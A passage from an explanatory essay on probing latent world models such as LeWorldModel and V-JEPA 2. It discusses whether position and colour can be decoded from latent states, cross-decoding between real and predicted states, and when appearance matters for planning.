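Position was already almost perfectly readable in the original model, so there was little room for improvement. In a separate task with a single block, the original model's R² was only 0.879. Training it to output the physical state raised R² to 0.983, reduced drift from 0.507 to 0.393, and raised planning success from 64.9% to 70.2%. Better readability may therefore help only when a model lacks some of the information.

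Similarly, *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) reports four models with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90 for the state of the Push-T scene, but planning success ranging from 49.3% to 92.7%. Kim calls treating probe scores as evidence of planning a common mistake in evaluating world models.

A missing position, on the other hand, can make planning fail. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls. One bounced on its own, and the planner had to steer the other to a target without hitting the first. Distances between latent states had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in the bouncing ball's position but almost zero with changes in the steered ball's position, and planning failed. A probe might still have found some trace of the steered ball, but the planner chooses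 actions by comparing distances, which did not track that ball's position.

### Cross-decoding in a world model

Researchers can adapt cross-decoding between seeing and imagining to world models by training a probe on latent states encoded from real frames, z, and testing it on predicted states, ẑ. If a colour probe works on both, the model's predictions encode colour in the same form as its observations.

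Success means less here than it does in a brain. Chang and colleagues did not train anyone's attempts at imagining to match their brain activity while seeing, so the match they found in typical imagers was informative. A JEPA's training directly reduces ‖ẑ − z‖², the difference between the two kinds of state. For a linear probe with weights w, the readings can differ by no more than:

|w · ẑ − w · z| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖ẑ − z‖

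If the probe's weight vector has length 2 and the predicted and actual next states are 0.1 apart, the probe's readings of them differ by at most 0.2. A model that predicts the next state well will therefore pass the test almost automatically, whatever the probe measures.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, ran a version of this test with probes that decoded the action taken between two latent states. In ordinary LeWorldModels, switching the probe from real to predicted transitions changed its error by only about 0.5% to 4%, depending on the task. The researchers then trained some models further to make actions easier to decode from their predictions. On Push-T, the error of a probe trained and tested on predictions fell from 0.17 to 0.01, but such probes did far worse on real transitions. These models had learned a way of encoding actions that appeared only in their predictions.

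The models could still plan with the private code. Success rose from 96% to 100% on Push-T and from 74% to 78% on OGBench-Cube. Extra training on real transitions helped more on OGBench-Cube, raising success to 84%. In both machines and brains, a failed transfer shows that two codes differ, but it doesn't show that the system can't use them.

The test is more useful for predictions many steps ahead, where small errors add up and a match is no longer almost guaranteed. Researchers could train one probe for colour and another for position on real frames, then apply both to predictions 1, 5 and 20 steps ahead. If the position probe stayed accurate while the colour probe got worse, the model would be preserving layout but losing appearance. If both stayed accurate, researchers would still need an erasure test to find out whether the planner used either colour or position.

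### Reasons to keep looking for appearance

Some tasks depend on appearance. A robot told to fetch the red cup has to identify which cup is red, even if it represents the room well. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that receives an image and the colour of the relevant object, and keeps different visual content depending on that colour. When the researchers gave it the colour of a different object in the scene, planning success fell in all three test environments. Colour mattered because it identified the right object, but the planner may then have needed only that object's position.

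Models can also rely on appearance when they shouldn't. If all the heavy blocks in the training videos are red, a model may learn to predict that red blocks move slowly, and fail on a heavy blue one. A position probe would not reveal this problem, but a colour probe could show that the model encodes colour, and erasing colour could show whether its forecasts depend on it.

Backgrounds can cause similar trouble. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) points out that an encoder given the whole frame will record a newly painted wall along with the goal. It suggests training encoders on pairs of views with the same layout but different surfaces, so that both views produce similar states. The proposal is untested, and an encoder that learned to ignore every surface might no longer recognise the goal.

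Finally, people who use a world model may need to know what it retains. For example, a company that stores latent states instead of video can use a decoder to test whether they reveal what the camera recorded. Appearance can also distort measures of physical surprise based on a model's prediction error. Hristov and colleagues found that changing colours raised the error in three models that predict the effects of actions, including LeWorldModel, even though the physical scene stayed the same. With V-JEPA 2 and a different set of videos, shifting the hue throughout a clip lowered the error. Recolouring videos could therefore change how they rank by surprise.
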